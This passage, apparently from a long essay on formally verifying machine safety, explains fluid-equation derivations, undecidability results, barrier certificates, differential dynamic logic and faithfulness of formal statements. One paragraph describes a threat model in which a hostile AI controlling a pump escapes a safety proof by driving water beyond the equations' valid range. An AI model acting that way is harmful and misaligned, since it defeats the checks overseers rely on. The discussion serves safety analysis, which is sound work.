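for some constant C. The short layers compensate for the first factor. For the second, suppose that ε is a billionth, *m* is 400, and each loop contributes a factor of √ε. (The exponents in the proof are much smaller.) Each additional loop then multiplies the number of diagrams by up to 400 and the probability of each by 0.00003, which reduces their total contribution to about 1%.

It was hard to show that nearly every loop contributes its own small factor. When three spheres bounce repeatedly off one another, the first recollision can fix their paths, and the later loops then follow without any further reduction in probability. Deng, Hani and Ma devised algorithms that cut a diagram into pieces of one or two collisions, in an order that reveals enough independent coincidences. They also used a 1998 theorem by Burago, Ferleger and Kononenko that limits the number of collisions among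 *q* hard spheres in empty space to at most the order of q^(q²). For three spheres, this expression is already 19,683. The bound is crude, but any larger number of collisions must involve another sphere, which adds a further coincidence.

The theorem also requires a smooth solution of Boltzmann's equation, and mathematicians have proved that one exists for long times only in special cases, such as a gas close to equilibrium. Ronald DiPerna and Pierre-Louis Lions proved in 1989 that a weaker kind of solution always exists, but nobody knows whether it is unique.

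### From Boltzmann to the fluid

*Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) extends the theorem to a periodic box, where a sphere that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite side. The paper then combines the extended theorem with earlier results about the second step to complete the derivation for one kind of gas. This gives the compressible Euler equations and, for small, slow disturbances of a gas at rest, the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations with an equation for heat.

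In the second step, collisions become more and more frequent. Every collision conserves the number of spheres, their momentum and their energy, so adding up Boltzmann's equation over all velocities gives the five balance laws of continuum mechanics. The balance laws alone are incomplete, as they were for the steel bar. But frequent collisions push the velocities at each point towards a bell curve, which the density, average velocity and temperature determine. The pressure then follows from the density and temperature, and small deviations from the bell curve produce viscosity and heat conduction.

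For this ideal gas, the constitutive laws follow from mechanics. Kinetic theory gives a formula for the viscosity, which is proportional to √(mT)/ε², where m and ε are the mass and diameter of a sphere and T is the absolute temperature. With the average mass of an air molecule and a diameter of 0.37 billionths of a metre, which physicists inferred from viscosity measurements, the formula gives the viscosity of air at room temperature to within a few per cent. The change in viscosity with temperature is a fairer test. Between 20 °C and 300 °C, the formula predicts a rise of 40%, but the viscosity of air rises by about 60%, because real molecules attract each other and are not perfectly hard. An engineer would therefore use the measured value even where the derivation is complete.

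### What the theorems assume

The derivation holds under these conditions:

- The molecules are identical hard spheres.
- The gas is dilute, so that the spheres' share of the volume tends to zero.
- Their starting positions and velocities are random and nearly independent.
- No external force acts, so the spheres fly straight between collisions.
- The fluid equations have a smooth solution throughout the period, which excludes shock waves.

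The limits must also be taken in a particular order. The quantity α = Nε² measures how often the spheres collide. The gas follows Boltzmann's equation when ε tends to zero with α fixed, and behaves as a fluid when α then tends to infinity. Taking the limits in the other order could give a different result. For example, the total volume of the spheres is proportional to αε. This tends to zero if ε shrinks while α stays fixed, but if α increases while ε stays fixed, it grows until no more spheres fit in the box.

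Deng, Hani and Ma do let α increase while ε shrinks, but very slowly. The collision rate α, the size of the solution of Boltzmann's equation and the length of time all have to stay far below

(log |log ε|)^½

This grows more slowly than almost any quantity that comes up in physics.

| Diameter ε as a share of the box | (log \|log ε\|)^½ |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.4 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2.3 |
| so small that \|log ε\| is about 3 × 10⁴³ | 10 |

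For air in a box one metre wide, ε is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the limit is again between 1.7 and 1.8. α is actually about 3 million. To bring it down to 1, one would have to pump the box down to less than a millionth of an atmosphere. A molecule would then travel about 20 centimetres between collisions, and the gas would no longer behave like a fluid. "Far below" also has no numerical value, so the theorem gives no error bound for any particular container.

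This limits the proof, and the paper notes that its bound on time would be hard to improve. The fluid equations are still just as accurate. Engineers have compared them with flows in pipes, wind tunnels and engines for well over a century, and those comparisons are much better evidence for the design of a ventilation duct than the theorem is. A verifier that accepted only assumptions derived from particles would have to reject that design.

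### Objections and extensions

Within weeks, the philosopher of science Shan Gao published a criticism, *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025). Gao accepts the mathematics but argues that a gas with a vanishing volume fraction can never acquire the properties of a dense fluid, so Hilbert's problem remains open. The objection is fair for liquids, because the derivation depends on molecules being far apart and those in water almost touch. It is weaker for gases, since the molecules in ordinary air occupy less than a thousandth of its volume. The revised abstract of the 2024 paper limits the claim to a rarefied gas of hard spheres.

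Bodineau and colleagues, who worked on the problem for many years, call the result a crucial advance, but they describe the direct derivation of fluid equations from particles that are not dilute as "far from being understood". A full proof exists only for systems with built-in randomness, where particles do not simply obey Newton's laws. One of them, Sergio Simonella, writes in MaddMaths! that deriving Boltzmann's equation and deriving fluid equations are two separate programmes within Hilbert's problem, which he associates with Grad and Charles Morrey.

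Later work has relaxed the assumption of hard spheres. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) proves the step from Newton to Boltzmann for particles that repel each other within a distance ε. Their collisions take time, so a third particle can arrive before the first two have separated. No limit is known on how many times a few of these particles can collide, whereas one is known for hard spheres. The proof handles this by grouping any long run of collisions among a few particles into a "box" and recording in detail only how the run begins and ends. OpenAI released a different proof on 6 October 2026 that also covers forces with an attractive part, such as those between real molecules. It gives no rate of convergence, whereas Deng, Jiang and Wu's theorem bounds the error by a power of ε.

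In both proofs, the forces vanish beyond a short distance. The attraction between real molecules becomes very weak but never reaches zero, and Bodineau and colleagues consider the problem fully open for such forces. But proofs of this kind are becoming easier to check, since Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, directed an AI system that formalized a related derivation in the Lean proof assistant.

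Because the derivation is incomplete, it is unclear whether a proof about a fluid describes an ideal fluid or a real one. *Which Navier-Stokes equation do you use* (2020), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog about turbulence, points out that the Navier–Stokes equations are exact for an ideal continuous fluid but only a first approximation for a fluid made of molecules. A theorem about the ideal fluid applies to water in a pipe only as long as the terms the equations omit stay small. A 2026 proof showed that the equations can produce flows in which those terms do not stay small.

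### A vortex with unlimited speed

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity and f an external force per unit mass. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right are the push from differences in pressure, the friction between neighbouring parcels, and the external force. The second equation keeps the volume of each parcel constant.

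Friction smooths out differences in velocity, and since Jean Leray's work in 1934 mathematicians had asked whether it always prevents the speed from becoming infinite. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that friction does not always prevent this. An internal AI system had found the proof in about 88 hours, and a second model translated it into Lean in 17 hours. The proof settles the version of the prize question that allows an external force.

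OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that for every positive viscosity, some smooth force confined to a bounded region can drive a fluid from rest so that its maximum speed grows without limit as time t approaches 1. The fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded.

The flow is a vortex. Fluid spirals in towards an axis and escapes along it in both directions. Without friction, a parcel that halves its distance from the axis would double its speed, like a skater who pulls in her arms. Viscosity carries some of this rotation back outwards, but the inflow replaces it fast enough for the speed to keep growing. If τ is the time left before t = 1 and *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, then

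- the radius of the core is proportional to τ^(1/2),
- its height is proportional to τ^(1/2 − h), and
- its speed is proportional to τ^(−1/2 − h).

Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the radius shrinks tenfold and the speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The core's kinetic energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, and therefore to τ^(1/2 − 3h). This tends to zero as τ does, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

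The theorem requires a force that stays smooth up to and beyond t = 1. Without this requirement, finding a force that produces such a flow would be trivial. One could write down any flow of constant density and define f as whatever makes the first equation balance, the same trick that made a hovering brick a system of classical particle mechanics. For most flows that reach infinite speed, a force defined this way would itself become infinite or change infinitely abruptly, so it would not meet the requirement.

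With the simple vortex, the force would still become infinite in a ring around the core. OpenAI's system added rapid oscillations there, which draw energy from the surrounding flow and carry exactly the momentum needed across the ring to replace the infinite part of the force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers, though the layers' combined force was not smooth.

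### What would happen to real water

These equations would stop describing real water long before its speed became infinite. Suppose a water vortex with a radius of 1 centimetre and a speed of 1 metre per second contracts as in OpenAI's solution, ignoring the small number *h*.

| Radius | Speed | Time left, roughly | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1 m/s | 100 seconds | nothing |
| 1 mm | 10 m/s | 1 second | the pressure at the centre falls by about one atmosphere, and the water starts to vaporize |
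| 7 thousandths of a mm | 1,500 m/s | 50 millionths of a second | the flow reaches the speed of sound, and the density is no longer constant |
| 0.3 millionths of a mm | a tenth of the speed of light | 10⁻¹³ seconds | the core is as wide as one molecule |

The first failure is familiar from ships' propellers, where falling pressure creates bubbles that damage the metal as they collapse. The equations for constant density include neither the speed of sound nor a boiling point, so they can't be used on their own to determine when they stop applying. Wolfram Science gives the usual condition, that all speeds must be much less than the speed of sound, and notes that well above it the fluid changes so sharply that it can't even be treated as continuous. An engineer has to add such limits separately, and together they make up the equations' domain of validity.

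A particle description does not have this problem. If the total energy is E and each sphere has mass m, no sphere can move faster than √(2E/m). Quanta Magazine reports that the singularity has no immediate practical consequences because fluids consist of molecules. The example fits Wilson's view that such a failure means the description has left out some physics.

A safety proof for a fluid must first show that the particular flow stays smooth, which is possible when it is slow and viscous enough, and that its speed and pressure stay in the range where the equations hold for water. Suppose a verifier shows only that the pressure in a tank stays below its limit in every smooth solution that lasts for ten seconds. If the force on the fluid is like OpenAI's, no smooth solution lasts that long, and the statement is true only because it applies to nothing. Painlevé's rod produced the same kind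 of empty guarantee.

### Carroll's claim about everyday life

Even if every description of matter fails somewhere, the most basic one could still hold wherever people and machines operate. In "The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes", the physicist Sean Carroll argues that we already have such a description. It consists of the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity in weak fields, a combination he calls the Core Theory. He argues that unknown particles or forces may well exist, but that they make no difference to anything that happens in everyday conditions.

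Steve Omohundro has used this claim against critics who say that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules. He says we have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, except near black holes and neutron stars, in the early universe, and at energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts. In his view, engineers' models of fluids and solids are precise formal descriptions of higher levels, which experiments and formal arguments connect to the fundamental laws.

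A physicist who sided with Omohundro on Carroll's claim drew a more limited conclusion. The physicist argued that someone with unlimited computing power could correctly calculate the freezing point of water from the Standard Model. Nobody can do that in practice, but physicists know how the fundamental theory leads to chemistry and then approximately to the mechanics of fluids and solids. At each stage they know what they are leaving out and why they can ignore it. Yet the same physicist probably agreed with the critics that this would not be enough to make formal verification work.

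The critic in this exchange was willing to bet against Carroll's claim, but had a stronger objection that would hold even if the claim were true. The approximations people use are local, with different ones for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and they rely on measurements at the larger scale. Engineers also add generous margins to suppress effects they cannot model. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict ice VII, a form of ice that appears under very high pressure. Another participant pointed out that Carroll would accept much of this, because he claims only that physicists understand one level of nature under a limited range of conditions.

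Chemists calculate properties of molecules and crystals from quantum mechanics without adjusting the result to fit, and they often come close to the measured values, so the critic goes too far in suggesting that nobody knows what the fundamental theory implies for ordinary materials. But for a verifier, the theorems about gases support the critic's main point. They begin with Newton's laws and hard spheres, which are far simpler than quantum fields, and after 125 years they still give no error bound for a box of air. Even when a physicist is justifiably confident that an effect is negligible, a proof needs a bound on its size. AI systems may now produce such derivations much faster, as OpenAI's work on attractive forces suggests, but a theorem about a limit is of little use to an engineer until someone adds explicit bounds for finite systems.

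A world model can assume the fluid equations instead of deriving them, along with a measured viscosity and the range of speeds, pressures and temperatures in which people have tested the equations. Carroll's claim is still useful because it implies that an undiscovered force is very unlikely to interfere with a pump.

Omohundro expects a hostile AI to look for flaws in our physics. He proposes using the known laws to calculate how much time and energy it would need to leave their domain of validity, and ideally building infrastructure that detects the attempt. For the Core Theory, this is a strong defence. The Large Hadron Collider, which exceeds 10¹¹ electronvolts, needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets. The models that engineers use have limits that are much easier to exceed. An AI that controls a pump can take water outside the range of the constant-density equations just by running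 the pump fast enough for bubbles to form.

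## Deriving safety from the laws

Even if the laws in a world model are true and determine exactly what happens next, an engineer still has to derive from them that a machine never enters a dangerous state. Whether a system ever gets from one state to another is called the reachability problem, and for many kinds of physical system, mathematicians have proved that no general method can solve it.

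These proofs go back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. If one could, another program could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do the opposite. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it does, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day. Similarly, a simulation that reaches the dangerous state shows that the system is unsafe, but one that has not reached it yet may still do so.

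### A particle that computes

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) extended Turing's result to mechanics. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Moore represented the whole tape as one point in a square. Roughly, the symbols to the right of the machine are the binary digits of one coordinate, and those to the left are the digits of the other. When the machine moves one cell, the digits shift one place, which doubles one coordinate and halves the other.

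A bouncing particle can do the same. It flies up through the square, and mirrors send it round to pass through again at a new point. Pairs of parabolic mirrors with a common focus do the stretching and squeezing, and a finite number of them can carry out any table of rules. Moore then softened the mirrors into a smooth field of force. The computer halts exactly when the particle enters a certain part of the square, so no general method can tell whether the particle will ever get there, even from the exact starting point. This limit is stronger than the one in the simplest chaotic systems, where prediction fails only because small errors grow, and someone who knew every digit of the starting point could look up the answer.

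However, the construction needs infinite precision. Each additional cell of tape halves the distances the device must distinguish. In a square one metre wide, the 33rd binary digit corresponds to the width of an atom, so a real device would have room for only a few dozen cells. A computer with finite memory must either halt or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself, so its behaviour is decidable in principle.

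Moore called his systems "somewhat contrived", but simpler ones have the same property. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proves that a particle bouncing between walls in a plane can simulate any computer. Miranda and Ramos note that a gas of hard spheres is also mathematically a billiard.

### Formulas and materials

Newton da Costa and Francisco Doria found a different kind of undecidability in 1991. As *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) explains, they considered systems whose energy is an explicit formula. No general method can determine whether an expression made from polynomials, sines and absolute values is zero everywhere. If someone multiplies a force by such an expression and adds it to a simple system, there is in general no way to determine whether the force is present, even though the motion may be easy to analyse with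 or without it. The undecidability comes from the way the formula is written, so an engineer can avoid it by writing a different one.

Da Costa and Doria also answered a question from the mathematician Vladimir Arnold by showing that no general criterion determines whether an equilibrium is stable. According to *Goedel and Physics*, the undecidable cases that would matter to physicists involve large numbers of different forces.

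*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) concerns the energy needed to lift a quantum material out of its lowest energy state. This energy, the spectral gap, largely determines how the material behaves near absolute zero. For every input *n* to a fixed computer program, the paper defines a material made of identical particles on a square grid, each interacting only with its nearest neighbours. As the grid grows without limit, the gap stays at 1 or more if the program halts on *n*, and there is no gap if the program runs forever. For a grid of any given size, the gap can be calculated in a finite number of steps, though the calculation is often too long to carry out.

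The result also applies to individual materials. If the axioms of mathematics settled every case, a computer could list all possible proofs until it found one that settled the case at hand, which would solve the halting problem. So there is some material for which the axioms imply neither that it has a gap nor that it has none. The same argument applies to Moore's particle, so some systems are safe although no proof of their safety exists. This is a further objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

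Work from 2026 shows how delicate such constructions can be. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, studied a later version in which the particles form a chain. It relies on energy differences that shrink extremely fast with the length of a segment, and for a segment of ten particles they are already below 10⁻³⁰⁸. Adding one particular disturbance, however weak, makes the gap decidable, because one then has to examine only chains up to a fixed length. (Other small disturbances may leave the undecidability intact.)

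Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, removed the influence of the material's edges. They found that an algorithm can prove better and better upper bounds on the gap, but no general algorithm can do the same for lower bounds. To guarantee a minimum gap, a designer would need a lower bound.

### Fluids that compute

Moore also asked whether a moving fluid could compute. González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025), in *Universality in computable dynamical systems*, describe how mathematicians built such flows for fluids without friction, partly because Terence Tao had suggested using a computer made of fluid to drive the speed to infinity. (OpenAI's singular vortex managed this without one.)

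*Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes steady flows of a fluid with friction in which a drifting particle can carry out any computation. The friction term in the Navier–Stokes equations is zero for these flows, so they are the same at every viscosity. But the fluid fills a curved three-dimensional space, and Dyhr and colleagues had to deform its geometry, generally by a large amount, to make the flow compute. In an ordinary closed tank, friction brings water to rest unless something drives it.

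The Barcelona university that led the work drew much broader conclusions in a press release, *Fluids such as water, air and volcanic lava can have unpredictable trajectories* (2026). In it, Eva Miranda suggests that the result may explain why the rubber ducks that fell off a cargo ship in the Pacific in 1992 never reached England. The theorem does not support this, because it concerns a steady flow in a specially shaped space. Storms and shifting currents are enough to explain the loss of the ducks.

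A stronger result came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by AI. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes a group of them about the Navier–Stokes equations in flat space. For any program, they construct a smooth force that sets a resting fluid in motion so that a marked particle enters a fixed region if and only if the program halts. In one version, the force is constant after the first unit of time, and the fluid continues the computation. The fluid's speed stays finite throughout. As in Moore's construction, the computation tolerates no error in the particle's position.

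### Machines with modes

Most machines that an AI system would control combine continuous motion with sudden switches. The standard model for them is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equation, and rules for switching between them. A water heater, for example, has one mode with the element on and another with it off. In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is undecidable even for automata that contain only clocks and a single stopwatch, which is a clock that can be paused.

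Such proofs typically store a whole number *n* as a quantity like 1/2ⁿ, so they again need infinite precision. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, explains what happens without it. A system is robust if every state it can reach under arbitrarily small disturbances is one it can also reach with no disturbance. For robust systems, a general method decides whether a given state can be reached. It runs two searches side by side, one of which must succeed. The first simulates the undisturbed system and stops if it reaches the state. The second tries smaller and smaller disturbances and stops when it finds a size at which the state is out of reach.

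Noise does not always remove undecidability. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) cites a proof by Daniel Graça and Ning Zhong that systems with unlimited room can simulate any computer despite small disturbances, because they can keep the codes for different tapes far enough apart. A real machine has limited room and energy, so this exception matters little to engineers.

### A proof for one design

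Such limits on knowledge are "inviolable", as the physicist David Wolpert told Quanta Magazine (2025), but they rule out a method that works for every system of some kind, and an engineer needs a proof for only one system. For example, a program that counts to ten will clearly stop, even though no general method solves the halting problem. When critics raise the halting problem, Omohundro replies that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. If a safe design has no proof, they lose a usable design but can try another.

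The reply is convincing for a pump or a brake, but it needs more care when a machine's controller is a general-purpose computer or a large neural network, because the machine's motion may be as hard to predict as the controller. The proof must then hold whatever the controller does. In the water tank, for example, a separate relay could cut the current at 85 °C whatever an AI controller outputs.

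Safety proofs usually rely on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every allowed change preserves. Entropy plays a similar role for insulated systems, because it lets us rule out some states without calculating what the system will do.

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie made this idea into a general tool for machines in 2004, which they called a barrier certificate. It is a function B of the system's state that satisfies three conditions:

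- B is zero or negative in every possible starting state.
- B is positive in every dangerous state.
- B never increases during any motion that the laws allow.

If such a function exists, the system can never become dangerous, because that would require B to rise from zero or below to a positive value. The argument covers every motion the laws permit, so it holds even when they permit several from the same state, as on Norton's dome.

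### A spring with unknown friction

Take a mass of 1 kg on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. Someone pulls it 0.1 m from its resting position and lets go. If x is the displacement and v the speed, the second law gives

v′ = −100x

The energy of the mass and spring together is ½v² + 50x², which is 0.5 joules at the start. Its rate of change is vv′ + 100xv. Substituting −100x for v′ makes this zero, so the energy stays at 0.5 joules for ever. The barrier certificate is

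B = ½v² + 50x² − 0.5

B starts at zero and never changes, but it is positive wherever the mass is more than 0.1 m from its resting position, so the mass never goes farther than that. This proves the bound without solving the equation of motion or predicting where the mass will be at any particular time. The engineer does not need to know the spring's stiffness either, because the bound is the same for any constant stiffness.

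Friction makes prediction harder, but the bound still holds. If friction opposes the motion with a force *d*v, the energy changes at a rate of −*d*v², which is never positive, whatever the value of *d* and even if *d* varies with time. The proof assumes only that friction never pushes the mass along, so it does not require measuring the friction, as predicting the position after a minute would.

Now suppose there is almost no friction and a nearby motor shakes the mass with a force of at most 0.1 newtons, about the weight of 10 grams. A steady force of this size would shift the resting position by only 1 mm. But if the force matches the spring's natural frequency and always acts in the direction of motion, it adds energy on every swing. The swings grow by about 5 mm each second, and after 20 seconds the mass reaches 0.2 m. The theorem about the spring is still correct, but it does not apply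 when an outside force is pushing the mass.

Once the engineer knows about the push, she can repair the proof, but she will need more measurements. If friction is at least 0.2 newtons for each metre per second of speed, no push of up to 0.1 newtons can take the mass beyond 0.1 m, whatever its timing. Unlike the original proof, this one needs a lower limit on friction and an upper limit on outside forces, and neither limit follows from the laws of motion.

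### Differential dynamic logic

For machines that also make decisions, the computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic, an axiom system in Hilbert's sense. Engineers have used it to verify, among other things, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a machine as a program built from six instructions:

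| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | set x to the value e at once |
| ?Q | continue if Q is true, otherwise discard this run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | let x change continuously for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | do either α or β |
| α; β | do α, then β |
| α* | repeat α any number of times, including none |

The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of α. The axioms break a claim about a large program into claims about its parts. One of them is

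[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P

so a machine that may do either α or β is safe exactly when both are safe. This makes the logic useful for AI. If a car is safe whether it brakes or accelerates in a certain situation, the proof does not depend on how a neural network chooses between them.

Platzer's introductory example is a ball that falls from height H and bounces. In the air, its height x and speed v follow x′ = v and v′ = −g, with the condition x ≥ 0. On the ground, v jumps to −cv, where c measures how much speed the ball keeps. The claim is that the ball always stays between 0 and H, which looks obvious but is false as it stands. A ball thrown downwards can bounce higher than H, and so can one with c greater than 1. If g is negative, the ball falls upwards. The proof works only after someone adds that the ball starts at rest, that g is positive and that c is at most 1. The invariant is again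 about energy:

v² + 2gx ≤ 2gH

The left side stays constant in the air and cannot rise at a bounce, so x never exceeds H. A failed proof attempt can reveal assumptions people make without noticing.

But the logic does not protect against a bad model. The condition x ≥ 0 is an assumption that the ground holds, and the proof cannot test it. If a careless modeller added x ≤ H to that condition, the program would discard every run in which the ball went too high, and the safety claim would be true of any ball. A subtler gap appears when c is ½ and H is 1 metre. The bounces then shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 1.36 seconds. Every run contains only finitely many bounces, so no run lasts longer than that, and the theorem does not cover the time afterwards, when a real ball would have come to rest.

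### Relative completeness

An axiom system is complete if it can prove every true statement that it can express. Differential dynamic logic cannot be complete, because it can define the whole numbers, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate settles every question about whole numbers. The definition uses the equation of a frictionless spring, which passes through its resting position at equal intervals forever.

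Platzer proved that his axioms are relatively complete, meaning that they can derive every true formula of the logic given all true statements about differential equations alone as extra assumptions. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) explains that relative completeness makes proving properties in a logic "no harder" than proving them in the theory beneath it. Combining motion with decisions therefore creates no new kind of unprovable statement. Platzer also proved a version in which the extra assumptions concern only step-by-step programs, so the continuous and discrete parts are equally hard in this sense.

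The theorem gives no method for finding proofs and no limit on their length. It also leaves open how to establish the facts about differential equations, which is where the difficulty with Moore's particle arises. A further theorem helps when the equations contain only polynomials. The axioms are then always sufficient to prove or refute that a proposed invariant, written as polynomial inequalities, is in fact invariant. Checking a proposed invariant is therefore mechanical, though finding one still requires creativity.

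### The cost of a proof

The spring has two variables, its position and speed. A drone that moves as a rigid body has twelve: three coordinates of position, three of orientation, and the rate of change of each. One way to verify a machine is to divide the range of each variable into 100 intervals and check every combination. Another is to look for a polynomial barrier certificate, for example one of degree four or less, by solving for its coefficients.

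| Variables | Combinations to check | Coefficients to find |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the spring) | 10,000 | 15 |
| 12 (a drone) | 10²⁴ | 1,820 |
| 50 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 316,251 |

The second method scales far better, but it fails if no polynomial of the chosen degree works. Checking the result exactly can also take a long time. Alfred Tarski showed that a computer can decide any statement about polynomial inequalities, but in the worst case the time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for *n* variables. With 12 variables, that number has 1,234 digits. Practical problems are usually much easier than the worst case. Robustness doesn't guarantee a fast answer either. Blanc proves that reachability for a class of robust systems is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for all of those problems.

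Engineers therefore try to divide a machine into parts. Twenty separate springs need twenty small proofs instead of one with forty variables. When the parts communicate, the proof for each part has to assume something about what the other parts send. *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2024) extends relative completeness to such systems and shows that their safety always decomposes into claims about the parts. It is still hard to find assumptions that make the separate claims simple.

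By late 2026, AI systems had made proofs much easier to find. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI ran up to 10,000 AI agents at once for its Navier–Stokes proof. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the computing cost millions of dollars. This was expensive for a single proof, but the agents answered in days a question that had been open for about ninety years. Most safety proofs for machines need far less originality.

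An AI system can search for an invariant by any means, including guesswork, and a small trusted program can check the result, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Better provers will probably make it possible to verify many designs that are too complicated for human specialists today. But they cannot decide reachability for every system, because Turing's theorem applies to them too. They also cannot use the equation of a spring to determine whether there is a motor nearby, because the equation describes only the spring.

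## Checking that the formal statement is the intended one

A proof checker checks a proof against a formal statement that someone wrote. If the statement contains a mistake, even a flawless proof establishes the wrong claim. A formal statement is faithful if it means what its writers intended. No program can fully check faithfulness, because the intention exists only in people's heads and in ordinary prose.

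The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short example in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement, and someone who tried and failed would soon recheck it.

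A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis replaced the equation p + q = n with (p + q) − n = 0, which holds whenever p + q is no larger than n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every even n from 6 upwards. All six kernels, the core programs that check each step of a proof, accepted the result, although 6 was the only one of 999,998 even numbers that 3 + 3 actually equals.

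Anyone who knows Goldbach's conjecture can spot that mistake quickly, but in physics the experts may not agree on what the correct statement is.

### Axioms for quantum fields

Quantum field theory describes particles as disturbances in fields that fill space. The Standard Model, the main part of Carroll's Core Theory, is a quantum field theory, and physicists test it with approximations and simulations that work extremely well. Stating exactly what they are approximating is much harder. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, survey several rival axiom systems. The most direct is Arthur Wightman's, which in plain terms requires the following:

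- The possible states form a space in which quantum mechanics can assign probabilities, and the fields act on that space.
- Observers in steady relative motion agree on the laws, as special relativity demands.
- A measurement in one place cannot affect a measurement in another if light has no time to travel between them.
- There is a vacuum, a state of lowest energy that looks the same to every observer.

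Building an interacting theory that meets these conditions directly is very hard. In 1973, Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader proposed an indirect method that uses imaginary time. Replacing the time t with −iτ turns the oscillation e^(−iEt) of a state of energy E into the decay e^(−Eτ), in units where the reduced Planck constant is 1. Time then behaves like a fourth direction of space, and the theory becomes a set of correlations between the field's values at different points, much like correlations between temperatures in different towns.

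Their most important axiom is reflection positivity. A point at time τ and its mirror image at −τ are 2τ apart, so the correlation between them is C(2τ). When the theory is converted back to real time, this correlation becomes the squared length of a quantum state. Physicists calculate probabilities from that squared length, so it must not be negative. The correlation C(τ) = e^(−Eτ) satisfies this condition. C(τ) = cos τ violates it because C(2τ) is −1 when τ is π/2, and the resulting theory would contain negative probabilities.

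Osterwalder and Schrader knew exactly what they wanted their axioms to do, which was to imply Wightman's. Even so, the 1973 version was missing a condition on how fast the correlations may grow as they involve more points, and they added it in 1975.

### Why four dimensions were hard

The usual way to construct a field theory is to start on a grid of points and let the spacing shrink to zero. But the field fluctuates more on finer grids. Even for a free field, whose particles never affect one another, the average square of the field at a point grows without limit. Each halving of the spacing adds about the same amount to this average in two dimensions, doubles it in three and quadruples it in four. When the particles interact, physicists compensate by adjusting the constants in the equations as the grid gets finer. A mathematician has to prove that the adjusted theories converge, and that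 particles still interact in the limit.

In the 1970s, mathematical physicists managed this in two and three dimensions, counting time, for scalar fields, which have a single number at each point. In four dimensions it fails for the standard scalar theory. A fairly recent proof shows that grid versions of that theory lead only to free fields.

Physicists were more hopeful about Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954 and which describes, among other things, the force between quarks. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, explains how it differs from electromagnetism. Light carries no electric charge, so two beams pass through each other almost undisturbed. Gluons, which bind quarks together, carry the charge they respond to, so they act on one another. The force becomes weak at short distances, which should make it easier to control the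 limit as the grid spacing goes to zero. Tadeusz Bałaban made considerable progress on the grid version, but nobody has finished the construction. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks for a proof that a nontrivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions and that it has a mass gap, a minimum energy Δ > 0 between the vacuum and any other state.

### The free field in Lean

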